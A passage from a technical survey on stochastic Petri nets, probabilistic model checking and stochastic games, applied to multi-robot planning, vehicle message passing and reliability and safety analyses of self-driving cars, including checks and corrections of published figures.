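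In 50 runs of one hour each, the hand-written policy did considerably better than random choices, and the computed policy did better than both in the long run. The experiment compared productivity and had no safety constraint like the one in the quarry. In 2025 the same four researchers published a journal paper on planning for long tasks, *Formal and scalable multi-robot coordination methods for long horizon tasks*.

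### Mixed teams and batteries

Treating robots as identical tokens works only if they are interchangeable. *Petri Net Toolbox for Multi-Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2021) extends these nets to mixed teams and describes software that builds the nets from a map. The engineer draws a small template for each action, and the software copies it to every location where robots can perform that action.

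Each type of robot has its own part of the net, and tokens never cross from one part to another. The parts connect only at actions that need both types. In the main example, two small vehicles inspect four solar panels, and a large vehicle carries batteries to recharge the small ones. The transition that starts charging can fire only when a small vehicle with a low battery and the large vehicle are at the same panel.

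To represent batteries, the software makes one copy of the small vehicles' part of the net for each battery level. A token drops to the next copy when its vehicle loses charge and returns to the top copy after recharging. Charge drops at random, but the controller chooses the next destination, so the net needs both random immediate transitions, which have positive weights, and controlled ones, which have weight zero. Bamberg had argued for this combination in 2012.

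The toolbox can maximise either the total reward or a discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less. With the discount factor of 0.99 used for the solar farm, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. Each inspection earned 200, and each small vehicle with a low battery cost 1 per unit of time. De Paula (2021), in *Multi-Robot Surveillance Task Planning Under Uncertainty*, a thesis on the same solar farm, gives the results of eight one-hour runs per policy in a robot simulator. It also gives the results of simulating the net itself:

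| Policy | Average time to inspect all panels, in the net | The same, in the robot simulator | Time with a vehicle waiting for charge, in the robot simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | 528 seconds | 614 seconds | 34% |
| Hand-written | 636 seconds | 642 seconds | 31% |
| Random | 3,155 seconds | 3,136 seconds | 81% |

The computed policy was 17% faster than the hand-written one in the net, but only 4% faster in the robot simulator. Some drop is expected, because the software picks the policy that does best in the net and so can favour one whose performance the net overestimates. The hand-written policy was not tuned to the net, and the net predicted its performance almost exactly.

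The computed policy also seems to have benefited from a gap in the model. The vehicles were supposed to inspect each panel once per round, but the counter reset when the last inspection of a round began, not when it ended. A second vehicle could therefore start inspecting the same panel immediately, and both inspections earned the reward. De Paula lists this among the likely reasons for the policy's advantage. The gap did no harm here, but a planner would exploit a gap in a safety constraint in the same way. An engineer therefore has to check what a computed policy does as well as its score.

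Better measurements can matter as much as better planning. In another of De Paula's tests, two robots vacuumed a simulated house. The computed policy took an average of 713 seconds to clean every room with rough estimates of durations and battery use, and 657 seconds with estimates from repeated trials.

Unlike the quarry method, the toolbox computed these policies without a general "wait" action. De Paula explains that allowing robots to wait in every marking would have made the model much larger. In the solar-farm net, only the large vehicle has an explicit action for staying where it is, so the small vehicles must always choose an inspection or a journey, even when waiting would be better.

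### Running the policy on robots

A policy for interchangeable tokens doesn't specify which robot should move, so the toolbox's execution software keeps a list of which robot each token stands for. When a robot finishes an action, the software fires the matching timed transition, looks up the new marking in the policy and sends the next command. The lookup is quick because all the planning happens beforehand.

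This arrangement relies on one central computer that must stay in contact with every robot. Caldeira's *A Multi-Robot GSPN Software Framework to Execute and Visualize Plans* avoids that single point of failure by running a copy of the execution software on each robot. In a physics simulator, this worked for up to three robots, but the computing load became too high with four.

The execution software leaves the details of driving to each robot's own navigation system. The talk *Petri nets for multi-robot systems* (Mahulea, 2025) explains how Petri nets can also help at that level, comparing them with conflict-based search, a common method for planning routes that don't collide. Conflict-based search moves all the robots in shared time steps and adds constraints and explicit waits where their routes conflict. In the Petri net, each place has a limited capacity, so the transition into an occupied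 stretch of corridor is disabled. The robot waits until the space is free, without a planner having to schedule the wait.

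## Several decision makers and positions in space

In the quarry and on the solar farm, one planner commanded every vehicle. On a public road each car decides for itself, and a Markov decision process represents this poorly. The maximum probability of a result is its probability when all the cars work towards it, and the minimum is its probability when all of them, including the engineer's own, work against it. An engineer usually wants to choose the actions of some cars and assume worst-case behaviour from the others.

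### Stochastic games and rPATL

A stochastic game is a Markov decision process in which each choice belongs to a particular player. In a turn-based game, every state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. In a concurrent game, all players pick at the same time, without knowing the others' choices. In both, chance then determines the next state.

A coalition is a set of players that act together. The logic rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards) puts a coalition in front of the operators P and R. In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues define ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥q [ψ] as true if the players in C have policies that make the probability of ψ at least q, whatever the other players do. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩R does the same for an expected reward. It has three versions, which count the reward of a run that misses its target as zero, as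 infinite, or as the amount collected along the way. The engineer therefore chooses the convention, whereas PRISM and PLASMA Lab each fix one in advance.

Suppose two cars meet at a junction without traffic lights. In each round, both choose to go or to wait. If only one goes, it crosses safely, and the other can then cross in a later round. If both go, they collide with probability 0.1 and otherwise brake and try again. (Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the same crash probability for two robots heading for the same square of a grid.) A requirement for the first car is

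⟨⟨car1⟩⟩P≥0.8 [¬collision U≤4 crossed1]

This means that car 1 can ensure, with probability at least 0.8, that it crosses within four rounds without a collision, whatever car 2 does. The result depends on who knows what:

| Order of choice | Probability that car 1 can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Car 1 chooses first and car 2 sees the choice | 0 |
| Both choose at once | 0.853 |
| Car 2 chooses first and car 1 sees the choice | 1 |

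If car 2 sees car 1's choice, it can copy it every time, so car 1 never crosses. A turn-based model thus gives one car knowledge it would not have on the road, and can predict certain failure when success is actually certain. Chen and colleagues' tool accepted only turn-based games, but *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) extends rPATL to simultaneous choices.

To compute the middle row, let v(k) be the probability of success that car 1 can guarantee with k rounds left. With one round left, car 2 goes, so v(1) = 0. With two left, car 1 succeeds only if the cars choose differently. Its best policy is to choose at random with equal odds, so v(2) = 0.5. Repeating the calculation gives v(3) = 0.738 and v(4) = 0.853. Car 1 has to randomise because car 2 could match any predictable choice.

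With both cars in the coalition, the guaranteed probability is 1, because car 2 can wait. In ordinary traffic the probability is closer to 1 than to 0.853, because a driver who copies car 1 also risks being hit. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe formulas for such cases, in which each coalition has its own goal and the software searches for an equilibrium, a set of policies where no coalition can do better by changing only its own policy. The junction has an equilibrium in which car 1 crosses first and another in which car 2 does. Both are equally good for the pair, so the cars still need a priority rule to choose between them.

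### Cars that pass messages in a dead spot

An rPATL formula names the members of the coalition, so membership is fixed for the whole run. This suits two cars at a junction, but not cars that cooperate only while they are within radio range. Schmidt and colleagues propose the Concurrent Alliances Spatio-Temporal Logic (CASTeL) for such cars. Their example is the message-passing protocol mentioned in the introduction, for roads without mobile coverage, such as a stretch of more than 300 km in New South Wales.

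In the example, a main road 100 units long runs from A to B. A side road joins it at T, 60 units from A, and runs 20 units to C. A, B and C all have coverage. The model divides the roads into zones and numbers them by their distance from T.

A coloured stochastic Petri net represents the traffic. Place Z holds one token for each car in the dead spot. The token (C, 10, A, 120, 2) stands for a car that came from C, is in zone 10, is heading for A at speed 120 and carries two messages. Places K and L hold plain tokens for the remaining capacity for cars and messages. With three cars and six messages in the dead spot, K has three tokens fewer than at the start and L has six fewer. These limits keep the number of markings finite. The net has five transitions:

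| Transition | Effect | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ent | A car enters and takes a token from K | 1 |
| adv | A car moves on by one zone | 0.04 × speed |
| cre | A car creates a message and takes a token from L | 3 |
| jmp | One car's messages all move to a nearby car that should leave sooner | 5 |
| ext | A car leaves and gives back its tokens | 1 |

A car with speed 100 moves at a rate of 4 zones per unit of time. Each move has an exponential delay, but the trip from A to C takes 81 moves, so the standard deviation of the travel time is only a ninth of its mean. The zones make journey times fairly regular, just as the exponential stages do for the life of the eight-hour battery. The model leaves out lost messages and drivers who change their route, and it allows only one copy of each message.

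### Bounds on distance

PCTL can limit the number of time steps before something happens. CASTeL can also limit the number of spatial steps, as in "the car reaches a garage within 30 zones". This would suit a car with a damaged tyre that will only last a certain distance. A time limit can give a very different result. For example, the probability of covering three zones within one unit of time is 76% for a car with speed 100 and 32% for a car with speed 50.

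Schmidt and colleagues suggest enforcing the limit with an extra place that holds n tokens. The movement transition removes one token each time it fires, so it can fire at most n times. In the dead-spot net, however, all the cars share the transition "adv", so the extra place would limit their combined distance. Limiting one car's distance requires a counter in that car's token.

Existing logics can express such a distance limit. If every move to a new zone earns a reward of 1, the distance driven is the accumulated reward. CSRL can bound both this reward and time, and Chen and colleagues include a reward-bounded until operator in an extension of rPATL.

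Other spatial logics measure distance across a network at one moment. *A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) presents the best known of these, STREL. Its operator "reach" could express that every car in the dead spot has a chain of at most three radio links to a car with coverage, passing only through cooperative cars. This fits the "coverage bubbles" of Schmidt and colleagues, groups of linked cars through which a message can hop out of the dead spot. A second operator, "escape", requires a route that leads far enough away. *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains that "reach" measures the length of the route itself, while "escape" measures the shortest distance between its two ends. In *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026), a STREL formula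 describes a motorbike with a pedestrian ahead within its safety distance. STREL has no operators for probabilities or coalitions.

*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a logic that divides a road into a grid and has operators for the cells in front, behind, and to the left and right. Formulas can also name a vehicle's position and refer back to it later. Tulcan and colleagues use the logic to describe following, overtaking, crossing a junction and joining a platoon. Their software searches for runs that satisfy a formula, and the number of runs grows very quickly. For two cars avoiding a road hazard, a two-by-two grid and at most three time steps already gave 16.8 million runs.

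### What CASTeL establishes

The dead-spot net is a clear and usable model, but the logic is still a plan. Schmidt and colleagues call their paper an informal overview and leave the detailed semantics and the performance tests to future work. They state their requirements in English, for example that a given percentage of messages should arrive in less than half the time the car that created them needs to reach its exit. They do not compute this percentage from the net, and the evidence that the protocol shortens waiting times comes from the earlier traffic simulations instead. As of December 2026, no follow-up paper with the semantics or the tests seems to have appeared.

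Existing logics can handle much of the example. *Performance modelling of access control mechanisms for local and vehicular wireless networks* (2019) combined coloured stochastic nets with HASL and the Cosmos tool to study how vehicles share a radio channel. The same approach could probably estimate how many messages leave the dead spot early. Existing tools do not support coalitions whose members depend on where the cars are.

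Schmidt and colleagues mistakenly write that a net with exponential rates, which they equate with a continuous Markov chain, is equivalent to a Markov decision process if it has reward structures. A decision process involves choices, and rewards do not add any. The three-robot net was still a Markov chain when rewards were used to count robot-hours and repairs, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a Markov decision process without rewards and add them separately. The dead-spot net would become a decision process if, for example, a driver could refuse to carry a message. Elsewhere in the paper, Schmidt and colleagues correctly describe player choices as conflicts between transitions that only the assigned players may resolve.

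All five transitions in the dead-spot net have rates, so the cars have no decisions to make. A coalition operator would have no effect on this net, because every coalition, including the empty one, would guarantee the same probability. Testing the new part of CASTeL would require a net that includes choices.

### When the cars drive out of range

A coalition based on distance can dissolve before it achieves what it guaranteed. Suppose a car heading for C at speed 100 carries a message and meets a car heading for A at speed 120. The carrier has about 60 zones to go and the faster car about 20. The carrier can hand over the message or keep it, and the faster car can deliver a message or discard it. The requirement is that nearby cars can deliver the message within ten time units with probability at least 0.7.

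Suppose also that cars are in range when they are at most one zone apart. The coalition then forms just before the cars meet, and three more moves by either car end it. Moves occur at a combined rate of 0.04 × 220 = 8.8 and the handover at a rate of 5, so three moves occur before the handover with probability (8.8/13.8)³, or 26%. The handover therefore succeeds with probability 74%, and the faster car is then almost certain to reach A in time. If the carrier keeps the message, it has less than a 0.1% chance of meeting the deadline.

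Whether the requirement holds depends on what happens to the coalition when the cars separate:

- If the members stay the same, as in rPATL, the coalition can guarantee 74% and the requirement holds.
- If the software updates the membership as the cars move, the faster car becomes an opponent once it is out of range. In the worst case it discards the message, so the carrier does best to keep it, and the guarantee drops below 0.1%.
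- If the faster car's behaviour is a matter of chance, the result lies in between. As a possible extension, Schmidt and colleagues imagine 20 vehicles of which 12 are cooperative, 7 uncommitted and 1 adversarial. If only the cooperative ones deliver, the probability is 44%.

The second reading is too strict for this protocol, whose purpose is to hand messages to cars that are driving away. The first is reasonable if every car runs the same unaltered software, but it would hide an attack by hacked cars, which Schmidt and colleagues also want to study. A full semantics for CASTeL would have to specify which reading applies.

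The accuracy of the 74% also depends on the length of a zone, which the rates don't specify. WiFi Direct, the radio link in the example, reaches up to 200 metres, so two cars that pass each other at a combined 220 km/h are in range for about 6.5 seconds. If a zone is 200 metres long and speeds are in km/h, a handover takes 5.8 seconds on average and has a 68% chance of finishing while the cars are in range, close to the net's figure. If the 100 zones of the main road instead cover 300 km, the same rate implies an average handover of 86 seconds, and the chance falls to 7%. The net would still give 74%, so an engineer who changes the zones also has to change the rate of "jmp" and the condition for being in range.

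Keeping the members fixed raises another problem if they have to coordinate after they separate. The usual semantics of rPATL lets each player's choices depend on everything that has happened, including events that a car out of range cannot know. A realistic policy may use only what each car has observed. According to *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), no algorithm can decide all formulas of this kind if the players have unlimited memory, so the paper's definition limits how much they can remember. In *Probabilistic Timed ATL* (2025), Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues study players with no memory and imperfect information in continuous time. They have built a prototype from PRISM and another tool.

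A lost radio link can also be modelled as a lost action, since the two cars can still drive but can no longer send messages to each other. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends alternating-time temporal logic, the non-probabilistic ancestor of rPATL, so that players can gain and lose actions during a run. A version of the logic also tracks how these changes affect what the players know, which matters when one car has not yet detected that the other is out of range.

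## Hazards, perception faults and safety monitors in self-driving cars

Most published safety models of self-driving cars follow a single car and treat other traffic as a source of random danger. In these models, a road hazard is a temporary situation that could lead to an accident, such as a vehicle braking sharply ahead. It begins at random and usually ends within seconds, whether or not the car has detected it. A perception failure occurs when the car's sensors and recognition software miss a hazard, detect it late, or report one that isn't there. A safety monitor is a separate device that checks the car's planned actions and overrides dangerous ones, for example by braking.

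A monitor's coverage is the share of failures it catches, which is 99% in the three-robot example. If a computer fails at rate λ and its monitor has coverage c, uncaught failures occur at rate λ(1 − c). Raising the coverage from 99% to 99.9% therefore reduces the rate of uncaught failures as much as using a computer that fails a tenth as often.

Failures have a common cause when one event produces them all. Fog can blind two cameras at once, and a power fault can stop both a computer and its backup.

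### When two channels miss the same hazard

Suppose a car has two perception channels, and each misses 1 hazard in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 1,000,000. Now suppose instead that 1% of hazards occur in fog, where each channel independently misses 1 in 10, and that neither channel misses any in clear weather. Each still misses 1 in 1,000 overall (0.01 × 0.1), but both miss the same hazard with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than if their errors were independent across all conditions.

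If each of two channels misses a hazard with probability p, and one misses it with probability α when the other does, both miss it with probability αp. The misses are independent when α equals p.

| Chance that the second channel misses what the first missed (α) | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% (the fog example) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 37% | 1 in 2,700 |
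| 100% (identical channels) | 1 in 1,000 |

Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) measured the 37% overlap in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*. They trained three different neural networks to recognise German traffic signs and compared the images that each got wrong. On average, each network was wrong on 6.3% of the images, and the errors of two networks overlapped by 37%. Two networks were therefore both wrong on about 2.3% of images, six times the 0.4% expected if their errors were independent. These networks err far more often than 1 time in 1,000, so the overlap could be different for more accurate networks.

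### A hazard every 18 seconds

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) models a car on a motorway as a stochastic activity network. The car starts with no hazard present. When a hazard occurs, the car either detects it at once or misses it. A missed hazard can go away, cause an accident, or be detected late, and a late detection can still end in an accident. The model also has a state for false alarms. The accident state is absorbing, like the hazard in the three-robot net.

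The hazard rates come from drone recordings of German motorways. Popov and colleagues counted a hazard whenever two vehicles would collide within five seconds if the front one braked and the rear one accelerated. At speeds of 100 to 130 km/h, the average gap between hazards was 18 seconds and the average hazard lasted 4.2 seconds. Exponential distributions fitted these gaps and durations only roughly. No data existed for the chance that a hazard ends in an accident, so Popov and colleagues tried a range of values.

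Some of the results can be checked by hand. If a hazard starts about every 22 seconds, a car meets 1.46 million hazards in 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving. A car that overlooks 1 in 10,000 hazards overlooks 146 of them. In the model, each overlooked hazard has a 0.011% chance of ending in an accident, so the chance of an accident over the 9,100 hours is about 146 × 0.00011 = 0.016, or 1.6%. Popov and colleagues report almost 2%, and 8% for a car that overlooks five times as many hazards.

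These results assume that the car never has an accident after detecting a hazard in time. If its monitor instead fails on one detected hazard in a million, the expected number of accidents in the same period is about 1.5, and the published probability of at least one exceeds 80%. Popov and colleagues conclude that the monitor must fail on fewer than one detected hazard in a million and that its reliability matters much more than false alarms.

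This ranking holds only if perception is very good. By one cited estimate, real systems overlook about 1% of hazards. At that rate, the car would overlook 14,600 hazards and have about 1.6 accidents as a result, making perception as dangerous as the imperfect monitor.

They also found that how long a hazard stays overlooked had no visible effect on safety, even when they made that time ten times longer. This is because each overlooked hazard in their model has a fixed chance of ending in an accident, however long the car fails to see it. On a real road, a car that fails to see a braking lorry for eight seconds is surely in more danger than one that fails to see it for 0.8 seconds.

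Popov and colleagues call the car's safety modest even when it overlooks only 1 hazard in 10,000. The car easily meets their threshold of one severe accident per 100,000 hours, which allows a probability of about 9% in 9,100 hours. They call its safety modest because they compare it with human drivers, who travel hundreds of millions of kilometres between fatal accidents and several million between injuries. The modelled car has one accident in roughly 60 million kilometres, but the model doesn't separate deaths from injuries. The car is less safe than human drivers if "accident" means a death and safer if it means an injury.

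### Junctions and slow traffic

A later version of the model, in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), separates accidents by severity. It is again an activity network, now with eight driving states, one for each combination of location (at an intersection or between intersections), speed (fast or slow) and braking (braking or not). Hazards exist only in the braking states. An accident is serious if the car is going faster than 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and minor otherwise. This rule considers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, so it would wrongly class hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h as minor.

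The rates of moving between the eight states come from recordings of human drivers. Drivers went from fast, free driving to braking 2,870 times, but some other moves were too rare to give reliable rates. The rate at which a fast car starts to brake within an intersection is based on two observations, and seven of the 56 possible moves never occurred.

The table gives the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours when a single part of the car is imperfect in all four braking states. The "driving policy" includes the planner and the safety monitor.

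| Imperfect part | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, which overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Driving policy, which fails at a rate of 0.00001 per hour | 1.2% | 2% |

Popov and colleagues also let perception fail in one state at a time. For serious accidents, failures between intersections did more harm than failures at them, while the reverse was true for minor accidents. They suggest that developers first improve perception for fast driving on open roads.

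The last experiments combined both kinds of failure and made the driving policy up to 1,000 times more likely to fail after a late detection than after a timely one. This hardly changed the results, because the car overlooked at most 1 hazard in 10,000. The risk depended almost entirely on how well the policy handled hazards detected in time. The perception figures were again optimistic, as the paper acknowledges.

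The policy's failure rates are per hour, while the motorway model gives a failure probability per hazard, and the two are easy to confuse. With 160 hazards an hour, a failure on one hazard in a million amounts to 0.00016 failures per hour. That is 16 times the higher rate in the intersection study, 0.00001 per hour, even though one in a million is a smaller number than 0.00001.

### Attacks on perception and monitors

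A cyber-attack can be a common cause of failure, because an intruder who gets into the car's software may be able to disable both perception and the monitor. Kosari, Popov and Roy (2023) study this in *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks on Perception* by adding a second activity network to the motorway model. The two share a place called "Compromised". In the model, attacks arrive every ten hours on average, half of them succeed, and the car takes an average of 10,000 hours to recover from a successful attack. These figures have no empirical basis, as the paper states.

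A successful attack worsens one or more of five parameters. It can make the car overlook ten times as many hazards or overlook them for 1,000 times as long. The other three parameters are the accident rates for hazards that the car detects in time, detects late or overlooks, and an attack can multiply each of these by ten.

Kosari and colleagues studied five attacks on a self-driving car. One made the monitor fail more often on hazards that had been detected in time, and this alone raised the probability of an accident in the first 100 hours to 14%. Each of the other four alone left the probability at 0.42%, almost the same as the figure reported for a car without attacks. All five together raised it above 90%. The study concludes that analysing one weakness at a time can badly underestimate the risk from a combined attack, and that protecting only the monitor may not be enough.

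The comparison has a problem. Without attacks, nothing in the model changes over time, so the risk should build up steadily. In the published table, it reaches 0.42% in the first 100 hours and then grows by 0.04 percentage points per 1,000 hours. These numbers closely fit a car that attackers compromise after 20 hours on average and that cannot have an accident while compromised. This would happen if the multipliers for the parts not under attack were 0 instead of 1, and Kosari and colleagues write that they initially set them all to 0.

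If this explanation is right, a car that nobody attacks has an accident probability of about 2% after 100 hours and 85% after 9,100 hours. The 14% figure for the compromised monitor would change little. The experiments could not show that the other four weaknesses are harmless, because in each of those runs the attack also prevented most accidents. They also could not show how much worse a combined attack is than the separate ones. The general warning about combined attacks is still sensible, since an intruder has no reason to stop at one component.

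### Three neural networks and scheduled restarts

Wen and colleagues study attacks and faults that gradually degrade perception. Their car runs up to three neural networks on the same task, and a voter compares the outputs. Each network is healthy, compromised or crashed. A compromised network still produces outputs but makes more errors. To measure the increase, they altered a random weight in each traffic-sign network, which raised the average error from 6.3% to 24%.

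The model is a deterministic and stochastic Petri net. Three tokens start in the place for healthy networks and move to "compromised" and then to "crashed", with a mean delay of 1,523 seconds (about 25 minutes) for each step. A crashed network restarts in half a second on average. A clock also restarts one randomly chosen network every 300 seconds, in case an attacker has compromised it without anyone noticing. Its 300-second interval is the only fixed delay in the net, so the model meets the restriction on such nets.

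Each marking has a reward equal to the probability that the voter's output is not wrong, and Wen and colleagues compute the long-run average of this reward. The last column of the table corrects an error explained below.

| | One network | Two networks | Three, as published | Three, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts only after a crash | 84.8% | 94.4% | 90.3% | 86.1% |
| Scheduled restarts as well | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | about 92% |

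Scheduled restarts help in every case, mainly because they are quick. A restart takes a network out of service for half a second, while a compromised network could otherwise produce bad outputs for 25 minutes.

In the majority vote, at least two of three healthy networks are wrong with probability 3αp − 2α²p, which is 5.3% for the measured values. Wen and colleagues give an equivalent formula early in the paper, but the version they use for their results multiplies one term by p a second time and yields 1.1%. The mistake is visible in their results table, where three compromised networks are more reliable (92.7%) than two healthy networks and one compromised one (88.2%). With the correct formula, three networks with scheduled restarts are hardly better than one, because their errors overlap so much.

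Two networks score best because the voter gives no output when they disagree, and the model counts this as reliable. With both networks healthy, this happens for about 8% of images. Wen and colleagues point out that the result does not hold where skipping an output is unsafe. A car can wait for the next camera image when it reads a speed limit, but may not have time when a child runs into the road. A separate reward for the share of images that get an answer would show how many outputs are lost to the extra caution.

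### Redundant computers under ISO 26262

Engineers also have to decide which computers should run the perception and planning software. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. It grades functions from A to D by how severe, likely and controllable the consequences of a failure are. The strictest grade, D, allows at most 10⁻⁸ residual hardware failures per hour. The standard often relies on a driver to take over after a failure. A driverless car has to be "fail-operational", meaning it keeps driving long enough to reach a safe place such as the hard shoulder.

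*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) compares designs for a self-driving car in a project with BMW. Each design is described as a dynamic fault tree, which the model checker Storm turns into a continuous-time Markov chain to evaluate CSL formulas. The computers have temporary faults at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and permanent ones at 10⁻⁵. Monitors cover between 60% and 99.9% of the faults, depending on the grade of the design. The rates are illustrative and do not describe real BMW cars.

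| Design | Probability of failure in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Three identical paths and a vote | 1.6% |
| Normal path, with a simpler safety path on two other computers | 1.0% |
| Normal path, with a safety path on one computer that checks itself by encoding | 1.2% |
| Main path, with a fallback path on standby | 1.0% |
| Normal path and safety path on the same computer | 6.0% |

The last design has the same redundant software as the second, but a fault in the shared computer stops both paths. Some risk remains even with separate computers, because some parts have no backup. For example, all four actuators must work, and their failures, at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour each, account for about 0.4 of the 1.0 percentage points.

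The rate of uncaught faults depends on both coverage and how often faults occur. Encoding raises coverage from 99% to 99.9%, but the extra load on the hardware makes faults ten times as frequent. The rate of uncaught temporary faults therefore stays at 10⁻⁶ per hour (1% of 10⁻⁴ before encoding and 0.1% of 10⁻³ after it).

The monitors fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so each has about a 10% chance of having failed by the end of the 10,000 hours. A fault gets through if the monitor has already failed, but a monitor that fails after handling the fault does no harm. An ordinary fault tree cannot distinguish these two orders of events.

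Temporal logic allowed Ghadhab and colleagues to ask more than whether the car fails. After losing its normal path, the car continues in a degraded state, with reduced functions. The probability that it fails without any such warning is

P=? [¬degraded U≤10000 (failed ∧ ¬degraded)]

For the second design this is 1.0%, which is nearly all of the risk. If the car must stop within an hour of entering a degraded state, the probability of failing during that hour is only 0.000004%. Shortening the hour would barely reduce the risk, so an engineer would do better to look for the faults that cause sudden failure. Ghadhab and colleagues also compute expected times to failure, which CSL can express with rewards.

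### Where to put the switch

In *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, Kölbl and Leue examine a smaller design decision in more detail. Their car has a main computer and a backup, which each plan a route, and a program that selects the backup's route if the main computer fails. In the first variant, this program runs on a separate, very reliable computer. In the second, it runs on the backup, which saves space on the separate computer.

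The engineer draws the system in SysML, a graphical design language. The QuantUM tool turns the drawing into a continuous-time Markov chain, uses PRISM to compute the probabilities, and presents the causes of each failure as a fault tree. Ghadhab and colleagues instead start from a fault tree. The safety goals are simple temporal properties, for example that the car never reaches a state in which both channels have failed.

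The probability that the car loses control during a one-hour drive is 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ in the first variant and 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ in the second, about 330 times higher. In the second variant, a fault in the backup can also disable the selection program, so the car loses control even though the main computer still works.

Kölbl and Leue then try to repair the second variant with better monitoring. The hardware detects 99% of its faults, and the software handles 90% of the detected faults, so the effective coverage is 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. Raising detection to 99.99% reduces the risk by only about a fifth, because most of the risk comes from faults that the hardware detects but the selection program mishandles. Improving the handling reduces the risk much more. The paper gives a risk of 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ when handling improves from 90% to 99%, but that figure corresponds to 99.9%. With 99%, the risk would be about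 3.6 × 10⁻⁷.

One of the measures makes the worse design look slightly better. This measure is the probability that the car needs its emergency mode and that the mode fails within the ten seconds it has to last. It is 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the first variant and 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ for the second. The second variant scores lower because it more often fails outright, before the emergency mode can start.

### A Level 3 electric car

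In *Study of Reliability and Availability in Autonomous Electric Vehicles*, Alves, Lima and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a car is in working order, whereas the other architecture studies estimate how likely a dangerous failure is. Their car is at Level 3, meaning it drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. They first combine the failure rates of dozens of components using reliability block diagrams, which show which parts a system needs in order to work. They then enter the results into a stochastic Petri net with a working place and a failed place for each of three subsystems. The car is available only if all three work.

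The powertrain fails after 62 hours on average, the steering after 63 and the automation after 405. Each repair takes one hour. These figures give an availability of 96.6%, or about 295 hours out of service per year. The average time to the first failure is only 29 hours, and the car has a 24% chance of a failure in any eight hours of driving. In the component data, which come from another publication, a steering torque sensor lasts nine days on average and a camera lasts 197 years. These data are probably too pessimistic or include trivial faults, since no manufacturer could sell a car that fails this often.

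Alves and colleagues varied the failure and repair times and found that the powertrain and steering affect availability more than the automation does. This follows from the input figures, in which the automation fails less than a sixth as often. They present the work as a study of safety, but the model treats all failures alike, so a dead battery in the garage counts the same as steering that fails on a bend. The model also leaves out whether the driver takes over in time, which largely determines whether a failure at Level 3 is dangerous.

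### How often nets, logic and rewards come together

None of these seven studies uses a Petri net, temporal logic and rewards together.

| Study | Model | Temporal logic | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov and colleagues, motorway | Activity network | No | No |
| Popov and colleagues, intersections | Activity network | No | No |
| Kosari and colleagues | Activity network | No | Only to read off the accident probability |
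| Wen and colleagues | Deterministic and stochastic Petri net | No | Long-run average |
| Ghadhab and colleagues | Dynamic fault tree, turned into a Markov chain | CSL | Expected times |
| Kölbl and Leue | Markov chain from SysML | Simple reachability | No |
| Alves and colleagues | Stochastic Petri net and block diagrams | No | No |

Ghadhab and colleagues come closest, and an engineer could translate their fault trees into nets using the method described earlier. Outside these seven, the 2019 study of how vehicles share a radio channel did combine coloured stochastic nets with HASL, which covers both logic and rewards, but it dealt with communication, not accidents.

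The activity-network studies had little need for a temporal logic. Their main quantity, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, is the single formula P=? [F≤9100 accident], which an ordinary solver can compute. Rewards would have been more useful. The motorway model includes false alarms but counts only the accidents they cause, so a monitor that brakes for every shadow would appear almost harmless. A reward for distance travelled or a penalty for each needless stop would reveal the problem, as it did for the strict monitor in the warehouse.

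## Storm, GreatSPN and the limits on model size

GreatSPN and Storm are free, open-source programs that can carry out most of the calculations described so far. GreatSPN, which researchers in Turin have developed since the mid-1980s, has a graphical editor for stochastic Petri nets and many programs for analysing them. Storm is a probabilistic model checker, like PRISM. It has no editor for nets but can read those drawn in GreatSPN, so an engineer can model a fleet in GreatSPN and check it in Storm. Both programs can easily handle three robots. Larger fleets can have more markings than a computer can store, and the several ways around this all have drawbacks.

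### The three-robot net in GreatSPN

*Stochastic modelling and evaluation using GreatSPN* (Amparore, 2021) divides the work into four steps: drawing the net, checking its structure, computing results and exporting them.

For the three-robot example, the engineer draws four places, four transitions and the inhibitor arcs, then enters the rates and the weights 99 and 1. "Fail" needs infinite-server timing, and "repair" needs single-server timing. In the editor's "token game", the engineer can click enabled transitions and watch the tokens move, which quickly reveals any arc drawn backwards.

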